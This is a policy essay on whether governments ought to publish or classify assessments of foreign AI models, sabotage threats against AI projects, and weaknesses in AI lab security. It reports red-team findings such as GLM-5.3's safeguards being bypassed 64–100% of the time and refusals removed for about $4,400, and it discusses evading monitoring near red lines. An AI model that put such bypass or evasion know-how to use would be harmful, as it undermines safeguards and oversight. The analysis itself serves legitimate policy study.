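UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, and ran only some of their usual tests, citing the model's hosting arrangements. Testing this early may reveal a little more to the developer, which can keep logs. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It did not reach the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI put GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score at 24%, while CAISI had reported 21% six days earlier. Readers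 who compare the two reports can see that a three-point gap on this test doesn't mean much.

Other testers can also disagree. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the companies Graphistry and Semgrep had each found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models in security work. Britain's AISI sided with CAISI, finding in its own tests that the model trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking. A government that relies on a secret estimate gets few such second opinions.

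### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026 and published the results on July 17. On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it through further training. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench. If its figures are comparable with CAISI's, Z.ai had closed about nine-tenths of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI's verdict on GLM-5.2 was still correct, but four weeks after publication it no longer showed what Chinese open-weight models could do.

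Anthropic's researchers then tested GLM-5.3 themselves. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier and restricted it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything similar. In November, the House committees drew on this comparison when they wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead no longer held in critical areas, especially cybersecurity.

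Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if people believe that rival models are dangerous. But GLM-5.3's weights are public, and others have tested the model. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though the leading models did better. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as the previous model at writing attack code, the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported. GLM-5.3 seems to have roughly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks. That doesn't mean it had caught up with the leading American models, which had improved since the spring.

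A secret assessment goes out of date just as fast, and fewer people can notice. Governments have held on to mistaken secret estimates before, as with the "missile gap" and Iraq's weapons. Rapid change also limits how long secrecy is useful. If a rival's position changes every few months, an old estimate soon stops being useful to the rival, but also to everyone else. By the time an AI assessment is released after a two-year review, hardly anyone will still run the model it describes.

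### The House report and its classified annex

The two House committees opened their investigation in April 2026 and published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on November 20. Its roughly 50 pages contain five findings:

- American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
- They choose the models for their price, performance and adaptability.
- Much of the models' progress comes from abilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models.
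- Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent on them.
- The risks are growing as the models improve.

The committees then make twelve recommendations, including a standard for recording where a model came from, a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and regular testing of Chinese models. One of the two public annexes covers state support for Chinese AI developers, and the other covers Z.ai (under its older name, Zhipu) and the Chinese army's cyber force. The last item in the table of contents is the classified annex, which has no other title.

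Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives many of the figures in the public text. Readers can check some of them much more fully than others.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Can a reader check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads on the main site for open models | Download figures | Largely, if the site publishes them |
| Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on one from Moonshot | Anysphere's technical report and the press | Yes |
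| Removing most of GLM-5.3's refusals costs about $4,400 | Technical testing | Yes, with the skill and the money |
| An AI assistant at Airbnb that uses Alibaba's models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day | Airbnb's answers to the committees | No, but Airbnb could dispute it |
| Six Chinese developers copied American models on an industrial scale, probably with Beijing's knowledge | A joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA | Partly: American companies can look for signs of copying, but readers can't check what Beijing knew |

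Most of this information could be obtained without espionage. The committees got the company figures by asking for them, and Composer 2's reliance on a Chinese model became public because an independent developer recognised it. The recommendation on recording a model's origin would be just as reasonable without the classified annex.

The claim about copying is closer to intelligence. In this kind of copying, called distillation, a developer collects many of a model's answers and trains its own model on them. The committees wrote that Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to do it. By publishing this, the US government tells the six developers that someone has noticed, and they may change their methods. But they probably knew already if American companies were closing their accounts, and the three agencies had published their advisory in September, so the committees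 added little to the risk. American laboratories that hadn't yet looked for such accounts had good reason to start.

The phrase about Beijing's knowledge presents a finding without evidence, so readers have to take it on trust. They cannot tell from the public contents page whether the annex supports the finding, supports something else, or contains doubts that the committees left out. The committees could have said which of the five findings rest partly on classified material, without revealing that material, so that readers would know where to be more cautious.

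### Does publishing help the rival?

One objection to publishing official assessments is that they promote the rival. Z.ai is a listed company, and according to CAISI its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in mid-July. It could profit from an American agency's statement that it makes the best open-weight model. But Chinese developers advertise their models anyway, and CAISI has often rated them lower than the developers do. If CAISI had kept its evaluation of V4 Pro secret, the public would have had less to weigh against DeepSeek's claim to be two months behind. The objection is stronger for GLM-5.3, which CAISI came close to praising, but Z.ai had published its own hacking scores a month before CAISI did.

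The other objection to publishing an assessment is that the rival learns what to improve. Moonshot could use the published results for Kimi K3 this way, since they count the tasks it completed at each stage of building an attack, but it can get the same information by running ExploitBench itself. Four weeks is a short time to read CAISI's results, train on them and announce a new model, so Z.ai's jump from 21% to 54% may not have been a response to the assessment. Publication may have had the smaller effect of prompting Z.ai to report hacking scores, which it did for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2.

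Some of the improvements a rival might make after reading an assessment would be welcome. If Z.ai had read about GLM-5.2's readiness to help build attacks and fixed it, Americans would have been safer. Z.ai did delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), though it may have had other reasons. Fasano and colleagues could still get past those safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques.

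A more serious drawback of publishing the assessments is that criminals can also read them and learn which model to download, although Z.ai's own announcement already contained most of that information. Officials can't warn the models' users privately because they have no list of them. DoorDash told the committees that it had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months. A company in that position needs the findings early. Allies need them early too. In late September and early October, an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, according to public accounts that the House Homeland Security Committee cited. Voters also need to know what the models do to judge a ban on Chinese models in government or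 spending on American replacements.

Companies that get the warning may still ignore it. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery expects them to put cost before security "as always". The committees' own example supports this view. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee publicly warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The warning had a classified annex, which was said to contain significantly more than the public text. Price was probably the main reason the carriers kept buying the equipment, but their lack of access to the strongest evidence can't have helped.

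The case for publishing depends on Chinese developers continuing to release their weights, and the committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it does, CAISI will have to test those models through the developers' own services, where the developers can watch and perhaps block the tests, or the government will have to rely on spies. A published assessment would then reveal far more about how the government got its information, and officials would have a much stronger reason to keep it secret.

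## Sabotage options and the need to be believed

Plans to sabotage a foreign AI project fit the tipping-off argument better than assessments of foreign models do. The rival usually doesn't know the plan, may never learn of it if the planners keep quiet, and could use it to protect itself if it did. But several people who write about sabotaging AI want it mainly as a threat, and a rival has to know about a threat to respond to it.

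### Capabilities that stop working once the target knows

Many means of sabotage depend on a weakness that the target hasn't noticed. Once its engineers learn of the weakness, they can repair it, and the saboteur has to find another. The political scientists Green and Long (2017) call military means of this kind "clandestine capabilities" in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. Unlike a new missile, a clandestine capability may not work at all once the enemy has heard of it.

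In the 1960s, for example, the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. American leaders kept this secret because they feared countermeasures, such as quieter submarines. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, who responded, and the United States needed years to regain part of its lost advantage.

Green and Long took their title from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks it with nuclear weapons, but it hasn't told anyone. A rogue American general attacks. The machine works, but it has deterred nobody. When the Soviet ambassador finally reveals it, another American general thinks it is a trick.

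Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls Henry Kissinger's definition of deterrence as capability multiplied by will multiplied by belief, where belief is the rival's confidence in the other two. If belief is zero, so is deterrence, however good the capability is. Announcing a capability without proof may therefore achieve little. Demonstrating it is more convincing, but can show the rival what to repair.

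### A worked example

Suppose a rival is deciding whether to race ahead with a powerful AI project. It gains 10 if the project succeeds, loses 20 if someone sabotages it, and gets 0 if it holds back. These numbers, like the others in this example, are illustrative. If the rival puts the chance of sabotage at p, it expects to get this from racing:

10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 10 − 30p

The result is positive when p is below one third, so the rival holds back only if it thinks the chance of sabotage is higher than that. Its estimate depends on what the other state reveals.

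| What the state reveals | Rival's estimate of p | Expected result of racing | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 7 | Race |
| That it has the capability | 0.5 | −5 | Hold back |
| How the capability works | 0.2 | 4 | Race |

Announcing the capability works best here because it raises the rival's estimate of the threat without revealing what to repair. If the state shows the method, the rival repairs the flaw and knows that the threat has weakened.

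Suppose that under full secrecy sabotage has an 80% chance of success, but the rival still believes the chance is 10%. It therefore races, and its average payoff is 10 − 24 = −14. The outcome may also be bad for the other state, which now has to carry out an attack it would rather have only threatened, and may face retaliation. Full secrecy makes more sense for a state that never hoped to deter the rival and only wanted to stop the project.

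The threshold of one third depends on the stakes. If success were worth 100 instead of 10, the rival would race unless it put the chance of sabotage above 83%, and the announcement would no longer be enough. If success is worth 10 but the rival expects to lose 10 by holding back, because the other state will race ahead, the threshold rises from one third to two thirds. A believable promise that the other state will also hold back would lower it again.

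The effect of an announcement may also wear off, because the rival now knows there is something to look for. If the rival's estimate starts at 0.5 and falls by a tenth of its value each month as engineers search and make repairs, it drops below one third after four months. Now that defenders can search their software with models such as Mythos Preview, threats that rely on a hidden flaw probably wear off faster than they used to.

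The search does use up some of the rival's time and money. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can conceal a weapon to delay a rival's response, or reveal part of it so that the rival spends money on defences against something it only partly understands. A laboratory that spends a year protecting itself against an attack that never comes has less time and money for training models.

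### What states have shown and hidden

Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* (*International Security*, winter 2019–20) found that, in long peacetime rivalries, states are more likely to reveal a clandestine capability when they might be able to duplicate it and when it is doubtful that the rival could counter it. This qualified the prevailing view among scholars that states had little reason to reveal such capabilities.

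Their earlier essay gives examples of both concealing and revealing a capability. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States developed a programme called Canopy Wing to interfere with Soviet military command, including the control of nuclear forces. The programme was unusually valuable, and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily, so the Americans had good reason to keep it secret. In 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. This revealed that the Americans could listen in, but they had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air-defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their procedures quickly.

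The United States seems to have let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect while feeding them misleading information about why. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. The partial disclosure apparently did little military harm, though it is much harder to show that it deterred anyone.

The main case in *Conceal or Reveal* is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. By the mid-1980s, outsiders could work out much of the policy behind it. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (Center for Naval Analyses, 1986) reviewed what American officials had said publicly since 1970 and concluded that a reasonable analyst would infer that the submarines were targets and would remain so. The officials had let people learn this while trying to keep secret how the United States found the submarines.

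Holmes draws a similar distinction between a capability and the technical details of the equipment. A navy can reveal that it can hit ships from far away and still hide how its missiles find them. Holmes adds that a weapon kept so secret that nobody can practise with it under realistic conditions may fail when used. Secrecy can also keep a government's own planners from knowing what its capabilities are. Green and Long quote an American wargamer who described secret capabilities as "magic pixie dust", because players had to trust that they existed and would work.

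The two tests separate the options for sabotaging AI projects fairly well. An intrusion that depends on a single software flaw is easy to counter and may be hard to replace, so a state should hide it. A state gains much less by hiding its missiles, since everyone knows that great powers have them and a large data centre is difficult to protect. But a government would hesitate far longer before firing a missile at a nuclear-armed country than before ordering a covert intrusion. So although a state can more easily prove that it has missiles, a rival will find it harder to believe that it would use them.

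A state that reveals a method may also teach it to others. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discussed this risk with Green and Long in *Correspondence*, an exchange about how technology spreads. This risk seems especially serious for cyberattacks, because criminals could copy some of them cheaply.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for using threats of this kind on AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI set it out in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. *Superintelligence Strategy* is about AI that vastly exceeds human abilities across nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of such AI might be able to overpower every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. If the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks,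 Schmidt and Wang therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to building superintelligence, and they think governments that foresee this will be reluctant to start one.

Much of the plan involves communicating with rivals. States would tell them about an "escalation ladder", a sequence of responses from mild to severe, so that a rival knew what was coming and had time to stop. They would also discuss which AI projects they could not tolerate. They would build data centres far from cities and allow some transparency about what happens inside, so that nobody attacked one that only ran a chatbot. None of this requires a state to publish how it would carry out the sabotage.

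Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* sorts the dispute that followed into three claims. For simplicity, it assumes that the United States leads in AI and China makes the threats, though the same reasoning applies if they swap places.

| Claim | Delaney's confidence | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence | 70% | Nuclear weapons may still protect China, or its leaders may not see the danger |
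| China then delays US AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% | There is no clear line to react to, and China may fear a war |
| The US gives way rather than risk a world war | 60% | Americans may think China is bluffing, or carry on in protected sites |

Each percentage assumes that the earlier claims hold, so multiplying them gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work roughly as described. Someone who accepts this forecast can still think that MAIM would be a bad way to run the world.

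The first claim depends on how large a lead the United States would have. Wildeford and Delaney argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI may improve too gradually for anyone to get far ahead, and that China could steal an American model to catch up. The small gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview in building attacks gives this some support. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025) that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems did AI research without human help, which they call an "intelligence recursion".

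China would also have to see this happening. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither side can watch the other well enough. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and leave no such trace. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 partly because its developers had needed much less equipment than their American competitors. Progress could also come in sudden jumps, and spies would have to watch many laboratories with several sites each. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and sabotage a harmless project. It might also miss a real breakthrough and act too late.

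Arnold adds that spying can provoke the rival, and that spies watching for danger may be tempted to steal what they find. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which they expect to tempt states into sabotage with or without MAIM. This is a fair defence of MAIM's motives, but it doesn't help a government tell which data centre to worry about.

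### Red lines and bluffs

The most systematic criticism is MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. It lists seven conditions for successful deterrence:

- The rival can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
- The state making the threat can monitor the line.
- It can communicate the line clearly.
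- The rival believes that it has the means to act.
- The rival believes that it has the will to act.
- The threatened loss outweighs what the rival would gain.
- The rival responds to costs and benefits.

MIRI thinks the red line is MAIM's biggest problem. Hendrycks had suggested drawing it at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, and expected such an effort to take months and be visible from outside. MIRI answers that the research might move too fast for anyone to react, and that a line so close to the danger leaves little room for error. AI also takes over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a laboratory crosses the line.

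MIRI also sees the plan as circular. States are supposed to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with a somewhat vague line and clarify it through talks. If talks failed, a small act of sabotage could show the rival that it had crossed the line.

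The power grid is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave it alone. The example is also a problem for MAIM, because if a vague threat of nuclear retaliation does deter cyberattacks, it should deter some of the cyberattacks that MAIM depends on. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same kind of threat, from the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage American AI.

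Sabotage may not be strong enough either. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that delay is still useful, and that a rival which protects its projects and refuses to talk has at least revealed its intentions. But if sabotage only delays the rival, the worked example's loss of 20 is too high. With a loss of 2, the rival would race unless it put the chance of sabotage above 83%.

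Delaney mentions that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so Americans may well think the next one is a bluff. If that reduced confidence in Delaney's third claim from 60% to 30%, the overall chance would fall from 25% to about 13%. Climbing the escalation ladder could restore some belief, but it would use up some of the hidden means, and each step could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

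### Letting a rival look inside

MAIM's call for transparency faces an old problem in arms control. States could save a lot of money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to what they call the transparency–security trade-off. Each side must see enough to catch the other cheating, but not so much that it gains a military advantage.

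In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. With the discount on future gains left out, a deal that relies only on spying can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that spies notice an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by having a deal, G is what the cheater gains if it succeeds, and k is the cost of trying.

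Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 0.5. Cheating then has an expected gain of 0.1 × 40 − 0.5 = 3.5. If spies notice 10% of attempts, the left side is only 1.9, so the state cheats. If they notice 40%, it is 4.6, so the deal can hold. Inspectors could raise τ to that level, but they would also learn things useful in a war. If they learn enough, the state that sent them has a reason to break the deal and attack.

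Coe and Vaynman think this happened in Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. It had no banned weapons programme left to hide, but the limited inspections never convinced the world of that, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the most successful limits covered large warships, which states could count by spying. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

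Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the trade-off is milder for superintelligence. A project would need enormous data centres that rivals can observe anyway, so confirming that they exist reveals nothing new. Developers could also separate the computers that train the most advanced models from those that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips.

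They are persuasive about the size and location of a data centre. But MAIM's suggested red line concerns what the computers inside are doing, and an inspector who can see that may also see how to steal the model or damage it. Some of MAIM's supporters could accept this, since they want each side's projects to stay vulnerable. Delaney lists avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity as one policy that would suit someone who prefers MAIM to an American race. But a government is unlikely to agree unless it is confident that its rival will remain just as exposed.

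### What a state could announce

A decision about sabotage includes a policy, a red line, the means, the target and the timing. The policy is the easiest of these to publish. Declaratory policy, which is what a state says publicly about when it would use force, is meant to influence other states, and it can't do that if it is secret.

This is also true of the opposite policy to MAIM. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to strike at each other's AI progress. Mazarr and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND had warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr would instead make society and the AI industry better able to withstand attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience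 first. Mazarr's approach requires some secrecy, because it would hide and disperse parts of the AI infrastructure, but the pledge has to be public to reassure the other country.

A government may prefer to leave its policy vague, as the United States does about whether it would fight for Taiwan. Everyone knows the policy is vague, so it is a shallow secret, and citizens can argue about whether the vagueness is wise. A hidden policy of sabotaging foreign AI would be a deep secret, and it would not deter rivals because they would not know about it.

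The case for hiding the means of sabotage is much stronger. A state can sometimes reveal that it has them, as in the worked example, but the technical details would mostly help the target make repairs. The case for secrecy is strongest for the target and timing, since a warning would let the rival protect the site or move its work. Whether to tell a few legislators with security clearances is a separate question.

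Publishing the red line is riskier. A rival that knows exactly where the line is can approach it in small steps, which critics of MAIM call salami-slicing. Suppose China announces that it will sabotage any American project in which AIs do all the research. A laboratory could have a few people approve the AIs' plans each morning and insist that it had not crossed the line, while working almost as fast as it would with full automation.

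How much evasion matters depends on where the line is. If everything just below the line is safe, a rival that stops there has done what the threat was meant to make it do. Evasion becomes dangerous when the line is close to the danger, and keeping the line secret would not move it further away. MIRI proposes a much earlier line, based on things outsiders can monitor more easily, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. An earlier line would delay some of the benefits of AI and give the rival more reason to resist it.

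An early line can also allow for mistakes in monitoring. Suppose, again for illustration, that a project becomes dangerous at 100 units of computing power and that spies may miss up to 30% of what a rival has. A project that appears to have 70 units could then have as many as 100, so if the line is at 70, a rival that appears to be just under it has not passed the danger point. If the line were at 100, a rival could have more than 140 units before it appeared to cross the line.

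A secret line would prevent deliberate evasion, but the rival couldn't obey it either. The rival might cross it by accident and take the sabotage for an unprovoked attack. Hendrycks and Khoja's vague line is a compromise. Delaney compares it to NATO's position on Russian jets and drones, which run a risk if they intrude even though there is no exact rule for when they would be shot down. Vagueness makes it more dangerous for the rival to creep forward, but it also gives the state that issued the threat an easier excuse for doing nothing. An early public line, with a warning that the state may also act against obvious attempts to get round it, seems better than either an exact line close to the danger or a secret one.

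The state should still hide how it would find out that a rival had crossed the line, because a laboratory that knows which signs foreign spies look for can conceal them and carry on above the line. A laboratory that knows only where the line is has to stay below it or risk getting caught.

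## Weaknesses in the security of AI laboratories

A country that could sabotage a foreign AI project also has to worry about its own laboratories. A rival could use a flaw in their defences to damage or steal a model. Premises 1 and 2 often hold for an unrepaired flaw, because the rival may not know about it and could use it to do harm. But the company that wants to keep the flaw secret is usually responsible for it, so it may simply want to avoid embarrassment.

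### Why a laboratory might hide a flaw

Publishing the details of a flaw in an AI laboratory's defences helps few defenders, because the public can't repair it. The flaw concerns at most a handful of companies, and an official could phone them all in a morning. A flaw in a web browser is different because millions of people need to know to update their browsers.

Some security weaknesses take years to fix. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft protections against the most capable foreign intelligence services, starting with those that laboratories must plan long in advance, such as specially constructed buildings and new security features in AI chips. If someone published the details of a flaw that only a new building could fix, rivals could exploit the flaw until the building was finished.

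A laboratory that loses its model weights can't get them back. RAND (2024) pointed out that a thief who has the weights avoids nearly all the expense of making a model, which for Google's Gemini Ultra came to almost $200 million in computing alone. The thief needs only the model's architecture (its basic structure, which the weights may reveal) and enough computing power to run it. At the time, running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that thieves could strip out a model's safeguards and redistribute it.

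These are good reasons to hide the details of a flaw until it is fixed, but much weaker reasons to hide how much a company spends on security or whether it meets a standard it has promised to meet.

### Arnold's proposal for state secrecy

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold wants the government to enforce secrecy at the most advanced AI laboratories. He doubts that rival states can watch each other's AI projects well enough for deterrence. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), he proposed three tiers.

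| Risk | What the developer discloses | What the government protects |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Very little, perhaps enough for civil society to keep watch | Nothing; these models stay unregulated |
| Intermediate | Mandatory transparency, with safety evaluations | Especially sensitive assets, such as weights and new algorithms, through state-enforced secrecy |
| High | Not specified | The models and the methods of building them, as state secrets |

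In the top tier, the government would also audit data centres and vet staff, who would need security clearances and continuous training. A model's tier would depend on how well it makes decisions and plans on its own, whether it keeps its goals when someone tries to change them, and whether it has dangerous uses as well as civilian ones. A White House task force of laboratory executives, independent computer scientists and security officials would set the boundaries between tiers. Arnold wants the government to share the cost of security with the companies.

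Arnold was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had proposed a law requiring laboratories to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold thinks disclosure works for products like medicines, but compares the leading laboratories to private nuclear facilities and argues that no company can hold off a determined state by itself. Arnold does not usually favour secrecy, and has "written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy", including a 2014 book on the failures of American open-government laws.

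Most of the protection in this plan would come from audits, vetting and stronger data centres, which would make theft harder even if everybody knew the laboratories had them. Keeping the weights themselves secret is uncontroversial, since every company that sells access to a closed model already tries to do so. The proposal is vaguest about what the public would still learn about the most dangerous models. It doesn't say whether the thresholds would be public, or who outside the executive branch could check that officials had put a model in the right tier.

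Arnold's own article also shows why some publicity is useful. It relies on a published report about laboratories' weaknesses to persuade readers that the laboratories are insecure.

### Training methods are harder to protect than weights

A rival can also catch up by learning how a laboratory trains its models. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to defend than this knowledge. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and most employees can work with a model without being able to copy it. Many researchers and engineers need to know the model's architecture, and a description of it is short enough to remember.

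The SL5 draft includes a physical limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. For example, if the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying them out would take about 23 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. But copying out a two-megabyte document explaining a new training method would take two seconds.

Thiergart and colleagues count research and software among the assets to protect, and say that a laboratory's building requirements depend partly on whether it also wants to prevent the theft of algorithms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the protection of algorithmic secrets as an open research question. Feith reports in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* that a jury convicted the former Google engineer Leon Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January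 2026, after he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI information while building a business in China.

Premise 1 holds for a training method only until another laboratory discovers it, and many teams are looking for similar improvements. Premise 3 is weaker for methods than for weights, because staff who change jobs take what they know with them. Arnold's plan to make methods state secrets would let prosecutors charge people who pass them on, but would also stop researchers from discussing their work with most of the people who could find mistakes in it. A government could at least publish its rules for protecting methods without revealing any method.

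### What a company can hide behind secrecy

RAND accepted that companies can't responsibly share everything they know about their security. But it saw a problem with letting each company be the only judge of its own defences, because a theft could harm people far outside the company.

Suppose a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and that a $300 million improvement would cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The company would save only $100 million on average, so it has a financial reason not to bother. Counting everyone's losses, the saving would be $1.1 billion. If the state of the company's defences is secret, customers can't go elsewhere, investors can't price the risk, and lawmakers don't know that they should require the improvement. (The numbers are made up, but the gap between private and public losses is probably real.)

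*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's executives had told staff and the board at the time, but not the public or the FBI. They had reasoned that the hacker took no customer data and was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Outsiders trying to judge OpenAI's security therefore lacked an important fact for more than a year, and the executives' reason for withholding it was not a fear of tipping off a rival state.

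Another newsletter article, *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, accused Anthropic of adding a last-minute exception for some insiders to its security standard. The suggested motive, that Anthropic could not meet the old version, is a guess, and Anthropic has since revised its policy. But the critic could object to the change only because Anthropic had published the standard.

Secrecy can also delay the repair of a flaw. In 2017, Ablon and Bogart of RAND estimated that outsiders find about 6% of a stockpile of secret software flaws each year, while Herr, Schneier and Morris put the rate at 15% to 20%. Suppose a rival has a 15% chance each year of finding a laboratory's flaw. If the laboratory takes three years to repair it because nobody is pressing it, the chance that the rival finds it first is 1 − 0.85^3, or about 39%, compared with 15% if someone makes the laboratory repair it in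 one year. Now that AI models can search for flaws, a rate of 50% a year may be more realistic, which would raise those chances to 88% and 50%.

Publishing the details of a security flaw might also speed up its repair, but a rival would learn of the flaw immediately and needs to steal the weights only once. It is therefore better to tell someone who can force the company to act, such as a regulator or an inspector with a security clearance.

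### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure puts pressure on a product's maker by setting a deadline, after which the details of a flaw come out even if the maker has done nothing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, normally gives makers 90 days. If a fix arrives in time, the team holds back the details for another 30 days so that users can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. In July 2025, the team began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week, naming the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. The flaw is then a shallow secret, meaning that outsiders know it exists and can ask about it.

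A 90-day deadline for disclosing flaws works well for software that a laboratory has bought, because the supplier's other customers need the repair too. It works less well for the laboratory's own systems, because no outside users are waiting for an update and the few other laboratories with the same problem can hear about it privately. Even an announcement without details could tip off a spy service, which would learn that the laboratory has an unrepaired flaw and is worth searching. If the repair requires a new building, the deadline would pass years before the work was finished.

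A laboratory could still work to a deadline if the consequence of missing it were something other than publication of the flaw. It might have 90 days to put a temporary protection in place and agree a repair plan. If it missed the deadline, the person who found the flaw would report it to a regulator or a congressional committee. The regulator could publish the total number of overdue flaws across all laboratories, which would reveal neglect without identifying any one laboratory.

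### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Governments find software flaws too, and they sometimes prefer to keep them secret. A spy agency can use a flaw in a popular program to break into foreign computers, but the program probably runs on computers at home as well, and anyone else who finds the flaw can use it against those. American officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell the program's maker about a flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" is Washington's word for each agency's interests.

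The White House published the VEP's charter in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw which is new and not publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which informs the other agencies. Those with an interest have five business days to respond, and if they disagree with the finder's recommendation they try to reach a consensus. A review board makes the decision. It includes the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, but also departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. The members consider four sets of questions:

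- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how easily others could find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and whether the maker can repair it.
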